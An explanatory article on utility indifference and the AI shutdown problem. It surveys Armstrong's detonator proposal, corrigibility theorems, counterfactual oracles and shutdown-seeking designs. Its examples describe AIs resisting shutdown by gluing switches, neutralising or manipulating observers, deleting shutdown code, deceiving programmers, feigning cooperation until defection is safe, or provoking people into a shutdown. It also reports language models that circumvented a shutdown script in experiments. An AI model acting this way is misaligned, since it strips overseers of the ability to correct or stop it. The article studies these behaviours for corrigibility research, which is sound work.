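# Utility indifference: making an AI value its shutdown as highly as its continued operation

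## Why an AI with a goal would resist being shut down

Utility indifference is a method for designing an artificial agent that has no reason to resist its own shutdown. Stuart Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, considered an AI whose overseers hold a detonator, and proposed rewriting its goal so that the explosion counts for exactly as much as its success. Later authors replaced the detonator with a shutdown button, and most discussion since then has used the name "shutdown problem" for the challenge of building an agent that is good at its work and still lets people turn it off. This problem is part of the wider subject of corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off.

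Utility indifference would be unnecessary if an AI let people switch it off anyway. A short argument from decision theory gives reason to expect that it would resist, and the proposed remedy uses the same few concepts.

### Utility, expected utility and conditional expectation

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows which outcome its action will bring about, so it ranks actions by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is. A conditional expectation is the same average taken only over the cases where some event happens, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one again.

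Take a robot whose utility is simply the number of cups of coffee delivered in a day, no matter who delivers them, and suppose that nobody else makes any. Its owner has an off switch, and the robot puts the chance that she will press it at one in four. If she does, the robot will have delivered two cups by then. If she does not, it will deliver ten cups should the grinder hold out and six should the grinder break, and the robot thinks these equally likely. So the conditional expectation is 8 cups given that she leaves the switch alone, and 2 cups given that she presses it. The overall expected utility combines the two (the vertical bar means "given"):

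E[U] = P(press) × E[U | press] + P(no press) × E[U | no press] = ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 8 = 6.5

In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the usual argument for thinking that an advanced AI would maximise expected utility. An agent whose choices do not fit any utility function can be exploited. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without reaching anywhere it likes better. An AI able to improve itself would have reason to remove such faults, so Omohundro concluded that it would end up as something close to an expected-utility maximiser. Philosophers still dispute whether this model fits artificial agents, but both the shutdown problem and Armstrong's answer to it assume it.

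### Staying on as a means

Suppose the coffee robot can glue its switch in place in the time it takes to make one cup. Nobody could then press the switch, so the robot would expect to make 8 − 1 = 7 cups instead of 6.5. It would therefore glue the switch, and would do so as long as gluing took less time than making 1.5 cups.

The robot's utility function doesn't refer to the robot or its survival. If the owner had a second robot that took over the round as soon as the first was switched off, the expected total would be 8 cups either way, and the first robot would not give up anything to stay on. In the original example, it resists shutdown only because nobody else makes the coffee.

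The general form of this argument comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He used "drive" for a tendency that will be present in a sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract it, and he listed self-protection as one. His example was a chess robot, which plays no more chess once it is off, so by its own standard being off is close to the worst possible outcome. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the example in reply to roboticists who reassure people that one can always unplug the machine. If the robot expects a particular roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, because a utility function that covers only chess puts no negative weight on murder.

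Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the coffee version of the argument. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he described self-preservation as a logical consequence of a machine having a purpose, rather than something innate or put there by people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, made the same point against critics who held that an AI would resist shutdown only if somebody programmed it to. Even a robot that is otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would keep it from its goal.

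Separately, an agent might come to treat staying on as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an odd case in which people want an agent to shut down, but the agent has learned to treat steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves, so it keeps running to take more of them.

### How far the argument reaches

*You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, a short encyclopedia entry on the slogan, limits the claim to agents whose designers have not taken measures against resisting shutdown. The agents must also understand that they can't get the coffee if they are switched off. Many systems lack that understanding. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It does not know that people could turn it off and could not stop them if it did, so whether it shuts down depends only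 on what people want.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically how common the incentive is. They modelled an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, with shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. Entering that state closes off all the others, so only fairly specific reward functions make it the best choice, and policies that are optimal on average across reward functions tend to avoid it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews this result and objects mainly to the further step Turner and colleagues took from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources and disempowering people, for which they offered no extended argument.

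Thorstad (2026) challenges this argument more directly in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that staying on can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of its goals taken together. If the agent also cares about what people prefer, a request to shut down gives it two reasons to comply. The request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and the agent would prefer not to ignore it. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found on the pavement but drops it when told to.

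He also finds the experiments unconvincing. In the most comprehensive one he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A plain instruction to comply reduced the figure to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the apparent resistance was probably due to ambiguity about which instruction took priority, so the experiment is weak evidence about goals.

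These objections weaken the argument as a forecast about AI systems in general, but they don't refute the conditional claim that an agent has a reason to keep running if its goals, on balance, are better served while it runs. The coffee robot is defined as such an agent. Armstrong's scenario also assumes that nobody knows exactly what the AI's goals are, so its overseers can hardly count on those goals including respect for their requests.

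Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another way to remove the incentive to resist shutdown. Their robot is trying to serve a person but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide. If she stops the plan exactly when it would be bad for her, letting her decide is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The robot's incentive to let her decide shrinks to nothing as it becomes certain of its objective, and can turn negative if she is prone to mistakes. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. Their example is an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. Such an agent would be willing to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried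 to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

### Why a built-in switch is not enough

Wiring in a shutdown switch so that the agent has no say works for simple systems, and Soares and colleagues call it straightforward. The switch becomes less reliable when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. Armstrong makes the same point about his detonator, which the AI could defeat by gaining control of the explosives, the detonator or the person holding it.

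An agent that can rewrite its own program could also resist shutdown by deleting the code that allows it. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, considers a program that searches for ways to make paperclips, to which its makers have added a function that halts everything when someone presses a button. If the program models the world correctly, it will predict that this function will lead to fewer paperclips, and its search will find that deleting the function is a way to make more. Omohundro had earlier argued, similarly, that a system would treat barriers to modifying itself as problems to solve.

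One could instead add penalties to the utility function for deceiving the programmers or touching the button. Soares and colleagues reject this too, because they think the agent's motive itself has to change. A penalty leaves that motive in place and gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the written definition of deception misses. Even if the search is likely to fail, they think it unwise to run a program that is looking for a way around its makers.

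### Adding a constant

The robot has a motive to resist shutdown because it expects 8 cups if nobody presses the switch and only 2 if somebody does. Armstrong's method adds enough utility to the shutdown outcomes to make up the difference.

Adding a constant to an entire utility function has no effect on behaviour. If every outcome is worth 100 more, then every action is worth 100 more, so the best action stays the same. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, like that of a temperature scale. But adding a constant only to the outcomes in which shutdown occurs can change which action is best. Each action's expected utility then rises by the constant multiplied by the probability of shutdown given that action, and that probability differs between actions.

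The coffee robot is an example of the difference. Suppose it can leave the switch alone, glue it in place, or provoke its owner into pressing it for certain, and that gluing or provoking would each mean making one fewer cup of coffee.

| Change to the utility function | Leave alone | Glue the switch | Provoke a press | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 7 | 1 | Glue |
| Add 100 to every outcome | 106.5 | 107 | 101 | Glue |
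| Add 6 to shutdown outcomes | 8 | 7 | 7 | Leave alone |
| Add 10 to shutdown outcomes | 9 | 7 | 11 | Provoke |

With 6 added, shutdown is worth 2 + 6 = 8, the same as carrying on. The robot is now indifferent, meaning that it assigns both prospects the same expected utility and would give up nothing to swap one for the other. Tampering would lose it a cup, so it does not tamper. The addition also preserves the robot's ranking of the ways the day might go if nobody presses the switch, and its ranking of the ways it might go if somebody does. It changes only how outcomes in one group compare with outcomes in the other. The method is attractive because it appears to remove the motive for resistance without changing anything else the robot cares about.

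That appearance depends partly on tampering lowering the robot's score. If gluing and provoking didn't lower it, all three options would score 8 and the robot would have no reason to prefer any of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the results of Soares and colleagues as showing that, at best, the robot is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### Neither preventing nor causing shutdown

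The problem has two sides, as the last row of the table shows. A designer who made shutdown very attractive to prevent resistance would get a robot that works to have itself turned off. Such a robot is useless at best. Soares and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent that cannot reach its own button deliberately does harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

They therefore require, among other things, that the utility function give the agent no incentive to prevent or cause the button press. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He also proves, under conditions that look mild, that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. One of those conditions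 is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about tampering itself. When tampering has no downside for such an agent, even a slight preference is enough to make it tamper, so the designer has to remove the preference entirely.

Thorstad drops the second half of the requirement. He does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. He is surely right about that case. A robot that notices a gas leak in the kitchen and knows its heating element could ignite the gas ought to ask its owner to press the switch. But the robot in the last row has noticed no danger. It provokes its owner into pressing the switch because someone added ten points to the outcome, and it would do the same in a safe kitchen.

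## The proposal to value destruction as highly as control

In Armstrong's detonator scenario, the overseers hope the AI will cooperate with people, but they want to be able to destroy it if it doesn't. Armstrong thought the detonator would make misbehaving only slightly harder for a very intelligent AI, because the AI could seize the detonator first.

In 2010 he also assigned probabilities to the scenario, so readers can work through it by hand. An observer will press a button in an hour if she sees the AI defecting, that is, trying to take control instead of working with people. The button triggers a quantum measurement, which has probability p of setting off explosives that destroy the AI. Otherwise nothing happens.

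The AI has three plans to choose from. It can cooperate. It can defect after neutralising the observer, by physical force, by psychological manipulation or just by distracting her. Or it can defect and leave her alone. These plans can lead to four outcomes:

- A: the AI is in control.
- B: business as usual, with the AI cooperating.
- E: the explosives destroy the AI.
- F: the AI's attempt fails for some other reason.

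Armstrong put the chance of F at 2 per cent if the AI neutralises the observer and 1 per cent if it ignores her, because having to neutralise her gives the plan more ways to go wrong. He didn't give values for the utilities. For illustration, let control be worth 100 to the AI, business as usual 60, and the explosion and other failures 0, and let p be 0.99.

| Plan | Chance of each outcome | Expected utility |
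|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | B: 100% | 60 |
| Defect, neutralise the observer | A: 98%, F: 2% | 98 |
| Defect, ignore the observer | A: 0.99%, E: 98.01%, F: 1% | 0.99 |

The AI neutralises the observer and then takes control, and it succeeds 98 times in 100. Less reliable explosives would hardly change its choice. If it ignored the observer, it would succeed 99 × (1 − p) times in 100, where p is the chance that a press sets off the explosives. That is more than 98 only when p is below about 0.0101, so the AI would deal with the observer first even if the explosives went off only once in fifty presses.

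### Setting the explosion equal to control

Now change one number. Let U(E) = U(A), so that the explosion is worth 100 to the AI, exactly as much as control. Neutralising the observer still scores 98, since that plan never leads to an explosion. The score for ignoring her becomes:

0.99 × [p × 100 + (1 − p) × 100] + 0.01 × 0 = 99

Ignoring the observer now scores 99 and neutralising her scores 98, so the AI defects in plain view of someone who can destroy it. If she presses the button, the AI ends up in control less than 1 per cent of the time.

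The AI's score is also 99 whatever the probability p that the explosives work, so the overseers can make them as reliable as they like without giving the AI a reason to interfere with them. In this small example, they could even set p to 1. Armstrong kept some chance of failure because his general version, built for realistic cases, derives the value of an explosion from histories in which the detonator failed.

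One reader of the 2010 proposal could not imagine how an explosion could be worth as much as being in control. Armstrong replied that whoever builds the AI sets its utility function, or the AI itself does as it improves, so the two are equal if the builder makes them equal. That is correct by the definition of a utility function, but it doesn't settle which outcomes the builder should value equally once "control" covers many different futures. A fixed value of 100 could also give the AI a reason to set off the explosives on purpose, a plan the table omits.

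Armstrong himself pointed out a more basic difficulty with the four-outcome version. To set U(E) equal to U(A), the designers must know which outcomes count as defection and how much the AI values them. If they knew that, they could set the value of defection to zero or minus infinity instead. With control worth 0 in the table, cooperation would score highest, with 60 points, and the explosives would be unnecessary. Armstrong meant this version as an illustration. His actual proposal was to make the AI value the two results of the detonator's measurement equally, which doesn't require the designers to identify defection.

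A commenter in the 2010 discussion thought that this only moved the difficulty, because designers who can inspect a utility function well enough to modify it can also check whether it favours outcomes they want. Armstrong answered that knowing a utility function is very different from knowing whether people would like the outcomes it leads to. Designers might have the whole function as code and still be unable to say which possible future scores highest. This seems a good reply for an AI with an explicit utility function, but it doesn't help with an AI that has no separable piece of code for its goals, a possibility also raised in the discussion.

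### The cost of resisting

The choice between ignoring and neutralising the observer now depends only on the difference between the two failure rates. Before the change, the AI stood to lose 98.01 points to the explosives and could avoid that loss by giving up 1 point through a higher chance of failure. After the change, it loses nothing to the explosives but still loses 1 point if it neutralises the observer.

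Any added risk of failure, however small, is enough to stop the AI from neutralising the observer. If neutralising the observer raises the chance of failure by c, the AI loses c × (U(A) − U(F)) in expected utility. When c is one in a million, the loss is only 0.0001 points, but an agent that maximises expected utility will still avoid it because it gains nothing in return. Armstrong made this point by saying that an indifferent AI would most likely defect without seizing the explosives because that would be easier, meaning that a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

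But if the AI loses only a little by resisting, a small benefit can outweigh that loss. Suppose the AI could do something useful with the explosives after neutralising the observer, so that control was worth slightly more to it then. It would again choose to neutralise her if that control was worth more than 99 / 0.98, or about 101.02 points. If the loss from resisting were one in a million, a benefit of about the same size would reverse the choice.

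Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same sensitivity in a simple game between a person and an AI. There is a one in ten chance that the AI's programmers made a sign error in its reward function, which would make it pursue something harmful. The harm is worth −50 to the person, but it arises under only one of two equally likely settings of her preferences, so it is a threat in 5 per cent of games. If the AI reaches a particular state, she can order it to shut down and it will obey, but it can also take a route that avoids that state. Carey set the AI's reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would expect from continuing from that state.

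If the detour costs the AI slightly more than the direct route, the faulty AI goes to the state where the person can stop it, and she has a strategy with an expected reward of 0.9. If the detour slightly benefits the AI instead, the faulty AI takes it, and no strategy gives her a positive expected reward. Carey considered the benefit just as realistic as the cost, because an AI might find another use for the button's physical parts or computing resources. The result applies to what Carey calls a very naive reading of utility indifference, in which the matching happens only after the AI has reached the button, but it depends on small costs and benefits just as Armstrong's example does.

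Carey also considered matching the value of shutdown to what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown. The AI would then be indifferent between the two, so it would often have no single best action. The designers could tell it to let the person decide ties. But shutting down would always tie with the best alternative, so the AI would defer to the person whenever it could shut down, and there would be little point in letting it act on its own.

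The two failure rates that break the tie in Armstrong's scenario are assumptions about the world, not consequences of the equality. *Human Control* (2023) makes a similar assumption explicit in a theorem about when utility indifference keeps an agent under a person's control. The theorem assumes, among other things, that indifference leaves the person watchful and still able to shut the agent down. An agent could be indifferent to shutdown and still violate this assumption, for example if the most efficient way to do its work happened to put the shutdown button out of reach.

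### Defection still beats cooperation

Valuing destruction as highly as control makes the AI easier to stop but no better disposed towards people. It still scores 99 for defecting and 60 for cooperating. To choose cooperation, it would have to value business as usual at more than 99, almost as highly as complete control. A commenter observed that an AI with those values would in effect already have what it wanted without a confrontation, so the overseers would have little need for the explosives.

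In some cases the equality makes the AI's behaviour worse. Suppose the observer sits in a well-guarded bunker, and an attempt to neutralise her would fail half the time. Before the change, cooperating would score 60, neutralising her 50 and ignoring her 0.99, so the threat of the explosives would lead the AI to cooperate. After the change, ignoring her would score 99, so the AI would defect. Armstrong accepted that under his proposal the explosives no longer deter the AI and can only stop it once it has misbehaved.

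Whether that is a good exchange depends on how easily the AI could overcome its observer. If it could do so 98 times in 100, as in the original example, the explosives were hardly deterring it, and making it ignore them gives people a real chance to stop it. If the explosives were already deterring it, equating the two values removes a working safeguard. Armstrong's choice makes sense given his assumption that the detonator would be only a minor obstacle to a very intelligent AI.

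He suggested that anyone who wanted both effects could install a second set of explosives, as separate as possible from the first, and leave the AI's dislike of that set unchanged. The second set would deter the AI, and the first would destroy it if deterrence failed. But the AI would have the usual reasons to disable the second set and to deceive whoever controlled it. If the same observer kept watch for both sets, the AI would again have a reason to neutralise her.

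### Safeguards the equality doesn't cover

A similar problem arises without a second set of explosives. A commenter in 2010 pointed out that an alarmed observer can do more than press one button. She might telephone the power plant's operators, or press another button that the AI doesn't know about. The AI is indifferent only to the explosives, so it would still try not to alarm her. The commenter expected it to seem fully cooperative until it had talked people into giving it enough power to survive every other countermeasure. By then, its indifference to the explosives would hardly matter.

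This objection casts doubt on the failure rates in the example. Armstrong assumed that ignoring the observer was the safer plan for the AI, with a 1 per cent chance of failure against 2 per cent for neutralising her. But if an alarmed observer had a 5 per cent chance of stopping the AI by other means, ignoring her would score about 94, and the AI would go back to neutralising her, which scores 98. Valuing destruction as highly as control would not prevent this.

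Second, the AI might have a better plan than either form of open defection. Suppose it could cooperate convincingly for some years and defect only when its chance of failure had fallen to one in a thousand. If it doesn't mind waiting, that plan scores 99.9. The AI would have left the explosives alone and the observer's button would still work, but she would have seen no reason to press it.

More reliable explosives would not solve this. If the observer notices a defection with probability q and the explosives work with probability p, the explosives can stop at most a fraction q × p of defections. The proposal lets the overseers bring p close to 1 without provoking the AI, but if the observer notices only one defection in ten, the explosives can still stop at most one in ten.

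Armstrong agreed that the gain might be small, though he thought there could be some. The AI might deal with all the other safeguards first and so give people time to react, since the person beside the explosives would be low on its list of priorities. That is plausible if the AI attacks the other safeguards openly. If it disables them in secret, or persuades people to give them up, the observer gets no warning. The objection seems to me correct

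 for an AI that faces several safeguards and is indifferent to only one. Designers could extend the equality to the others, but only to those they can specify in advance, and a telephone call to the power plant is the kind of thing they would be likely to miss.

### An oracle indifferent to its own answers

Armstrong said in the same discussion that the explosives were not an ideal example and that indifference might be more useful for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle can still affect the world through what people do after reading its answers, so it might word them to manipulate its readers. Armstrong suggested passing each answer through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone saw it, and making the oracle indifferent to whether that happened. The oracle would then gain nothing from an answer's effect on its readers.

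Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed a related design that they called the counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with zero reward as soon as it has answered, and people read the answer only afterwards. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy:

reward = I × S(answer, truth)

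Here I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it, and S is a scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, that gives the highest average score to an honest estimate. The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so its best policy is to predict what would happen in that case, and it would gain nothing by persuading readers to release it.

The design depends on an automatic checker that the oracle can't manipulate, and on questions that the checker can settle. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. People also can't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

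Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw its prediction. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company whose fixed amount was 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The only correct public prediction for that company was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the public ones.

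Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption behind it, that nobody reads it, is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world. Asking instead what will happen once people have read the answer creates another problem, because several different answers may each prove correct if announced. For example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. Investors would react to the oracle's figure, so either 10 per cent or 90 per cent would prove correct if announced. By picking one, the oracle would be choosing the company's future. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that it has no choice to make.

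## Why a fixed value for shutdown does not work

In both examples so far, someone chose the value of shutdown by hand, setting it at 8 cups for the coffee robot and 100 points for Armstrong's AI. The choice was easy because each example stated what continued operation would be worth. The designers of a real system would have to choose before they knew that. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, built a small model to work out what an agent does when the chosen value is wrong.

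### The button model

In the model, the agent takes a first action. Its programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which can be to shut down.

The designers start with two utility functions. The normal goal, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown goal, U_S, gives a constant c if the agent shuts down after somebody presses the shutdown button, and some lower amount if it doesn't. The designers combine the two so that the agent follows U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

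Giving shutdown a fixed value c causes a problem in the first step, when the agent can still affect whether anyone presses the button. The agent then compares c with the value of carrying on, but the two values come from separate utility functions with no common scale. In the last step, once somebody has pressed the button, the size of c doesn't matter. Shutting down is worth c and everything else is worth less, so the agent shuts down.

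Soares and colleagues consider an action, such as deceiving the programmers, that scores lower on U_N than the agent's default action but makes a press less likely. Their Theorem 1 states that the agent will prefer this action to the default if c is below some threshold. Theorem 2 states that if c is above some threshold, the agent will prefer an action that scores lower on U_N but makes a press more likely.

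A single inequality covers both theorems. Let V be the value of carrying on after the default action, k the cost of manipulation, p the chance of a press by default and m the chance of a press after manipulation. The agent manipulates its programmers when

(p − m) × (V − c) > (1 − m) × k

The left side is what the agent gains by shifting probability from shutdown to continued running. The right side is the expected loss of utility, which the agent incurs only if it keeps running. If manipulation makes a press less likely, p − m is positive, and a low enough c makes the inequality true. If manipulation makes a press more likely, p − m is negative, and a high enough c makes it true.

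Some actions that fit these definitions are harmless, as Soares and colleagues point out. For example, an agent might take extra care to ensure that a new helper program obeys the button, which might reassure its programmers and make them less likely to press it. But the theorems require only one harmful action of the same form.

### How much room the designers have

Suppose normal operation is worth 100 and manipulation costs 1. The chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to provoke one. The expected utilities are:

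Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c = 50 + 0.5c

Prevent a press: 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × c = 89.1 + 0.1c

Provoke a press: 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × c = 9.9 + 0.9c

Leaving the button alone is the AI's best option only if c is between 97.75 and 100.25. If c is lower, the AI does better by preventing a press, and if c is higher, it does better by provoking one.

| Value of c | Leave alone | Prevent | Provoke | The agent's choice |
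|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 98.1 | 90.9 | Prevent |
| 99 | 99.5 | 99 | 99 | Leave alone |
| 110 | 105 | 100.1 | 108.9 | Provoke |

The safe range extends 2.25 points below 100 but only 0.25 above it, because manipulation reduces the agent's utility only if the agent keeps running. An agent that tries to prevent a press will probably keep running, so its expected loss is 0.9. If it tries to provoke a press, it will probably be shut down, so its expected loss is 0.1. Dividing each loss by 0.4, the change in the chance of a press, gives 2.25 and 0.25.

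Both margins are proportional to the utility the agent loses by manipulating people. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, c must lie between 99.775 and 100.025. If it loses 0.01, c must lie between 99.9775 and 100.0025. If it loses nothing, only c = 100 remains, and the agent is then indifferent between all three actions. A more capable agent would presumably lose less utility by misleading people, so designers would have less room for error in choosing c.

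The range also depends on how likely people are to press the button. Suppose the default chance is only 1 in 100, and the agent could remove it by giving up 1 point of utility. It would do so only if c were below zero, so designers could set c almost 100 points too low without giving the agent a reason to interfere. But this tolerance lasts only while people have little reason to press the button. If the agent starts to do something alarming and the chance of a press rises to one half, the agent would give up 1 point to remove that chance at any c below 98.

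### A windfall and a loss

In this simple model, the designers can remove both incentives by setting c to the most that U_N could give the agent if nobody pressed the button, which is 100 in the example. But they may not know that amount when they build the agent, and it can change a great deal while the agent runs. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wins the lottery.

Suppose the designers set c, the fixed value for shutdown, to 100, which is also the value of carrying on. A windfall then raises the value of carrying on to 150, while the chances of a press and the utility the agent loses by manipulating the button stay the same. Leaving the button alone is now worth 125 and preventing a press is worth 144.1, so the agent prevents it. If a loss reduced the value of carrying on to 60, leaving the button alone would be worth 80 and provoking a press 95.9, so the agent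 would try to get itself shut down.

No constant works both before and after the windfall. After it, c would have to lie between 147.75 and 150.25, and that range doesn't overlap with the original one. Soares and colleagues therefore replaced the constant with a correction term that changes with the agent's prospects.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no single reward function can meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues across all environments in which an agent can switch itself off and can also tamper with its reward. Switching off gives the agent a reward of zero forever, while tampering replaces its reward with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn in a single step. The paper's remedy is to keep several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with the ones for safety ahead of the one for the agent's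 task. The result assumes that tampering yields this much reward, so a particular system without that option might still behave well with a single reward.

### Making shutdown the only goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept the motive that Theorem 2 describes and try to use it. They propose an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. People would put obstacles between the AI and its shutdown, and remove them once it had done the work they wanted. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe. An AI that couldn't crack the safe's codes would have to complete tasks to get access. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so it would have no reason to use that skill against people.

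Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for this design. First, shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define it as a fall in the AI's use of computing power below some threshold. Second, they could train the AI by rewarding it whenever it pressed a shutdown button. Third, the same goal would suit any task, since people can attach whatever work they like to it. Goldstein and Robinson admit that training could still go wrong. The AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

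Another benefit is that the AI would be less likely to go to extremes to make sure it had succeeded. An AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has. Even after making a million, it has a reason to count again and make a few more, and it could continue until it competes with people for resources. An AI that has shut down does nothing more, so it could take such precautions only beforehand. It is also hard to see how an AI could be mistaken about whether it had shut down, at least if shutting down means that it no longer exists.

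The goal's last benefit is that it acts as a tripwire. If designers arrange the obstacles so that the AI can get past them only with a dangerous ability, an AI that develops the ability will reveal it by shutting down, so nobody has to watch for it.

### Provoking people into pressing the button

Soares and colleagues had already described the main danger, an agent that does harm so that its programmers will switch it off. In an earlier draft posted online, Goldstein and Robinson replied that such manipulation would not do people significant harm, because the AI would shut down and people could start again with another one.

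Several readers of the draft disagreed. They thought that most tasks people would want a very capable AI to do would be far easier to fail catastrophically than to complete, and that either outcome would get the AI switched off. One pointed out that killing thousands of people would certainly be enough to get it switched off. Another compared the design with an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless somebody pays for a staples factory. That AI has some reason not to make the threat, because people can respond by switching it off, which it wants to avoid. An AI that wants to be off loses nothing if people respond that way, because it was demanding to be switched off.

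One reply in the same discussion was that people should commit to switching such an AI off as soon as it makes a plausible threat. The AI would then have no need to carry out its threats, but making them would be its easiest route to shutdown, so it would do no useful work.

In their published paper, Goldstein and Robinson treat provocation as a sign that people have designed the obstacles badly. If an AI meant to produce cute animal pictures starts producing disturbing ones, people can switch it off and build the next version so that misbehaving serves its goal less well than working. For this purpose, they suggest a "slow shutdown", in which people would reduce the AI's computing power until it was almost off and could no longer manipulate anyone. The AI would learn that good work gets it to its goal faster.

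This reply works if the first provocation is mild and people can slow the AI down whenever they like, but not if the first provocation is a catastrophe. The incentive is also a problem, because an AI with this goal chooses whatever makes shutdown most likely. If finishing its task leads to shutdown 95% of the time and attacking people does so 99% of the time, it attacks. To make it prefer the task, people would have to be less willing to switch off a dangerous AI than a helpful one. A slow shutdown does this by keeping a dangerous AI running at low power when its overseers would most want it off.

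Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test how AIs are built, and giving the AIs that people use some other goal. They acknowledge that this would spare users the provocation but also remove the tripwire. They accept that avoiding manipulation is the main advantage of utility indifference over their proposal, but they consider manipulation a less serious problem than the difficulty of training an AI to hold two goals in exact balance.

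### A way out that is easier than provocation

Conitzer (2026) works out the obstacles in more detail in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. In his design, the AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work when it can't. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could break out and reach a fast, reliable off button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it.

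The designers guard against a particular ability by adding an exit that requires it. If they worry that the AI might gain free access to the web, they can put up a public page that shuts the AI down when it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can set puzzles about what other people think, and make these easier than manipulating a real person. An AI able to manipulate its overseers would then solve the puzzles first and switch itself off.

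This works better against a skilled manipulator than trying again after each failure, but it does less to prevent crude provocation. An AI that can only exchange text messages with people could still alarm them with threats or disturbing pictures, which takes little of the skill that the puzzles measure.

Conitzer lists the assumptions needed to prove that the design keeps people safe. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which an AI can escape the inner sandbox. People must test an AI between those two levels, and finish testing it before they build anything stronger. That AI must break out and press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger AIs. Under these assumptions nobody ever creates a dangerous AI, but Conitzer calls them rather strong. The last is perhaps the hardest to believe, since a company whose AI keeps switching itself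 off could strengthen the inner sandbox and continue building stronger AIs.

He also warns that an AI might work for years before solving the puzzle that lets it switch itself off, by which time people might depend on it. He therefore recommends puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that can act at once, switch itself off or wait for a person's decision. This robot also gives shutdown a fixed value, zero, which is what shutdown is worth to the person. The robot's plan is worth U to her, but the robot doesn't know U.

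Suppose the robot assigns its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she knows what the plan is worth and stops the robot only when the plan is bad, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore waits, and if she stops it, it prefers being stopped to carrying out the plan.

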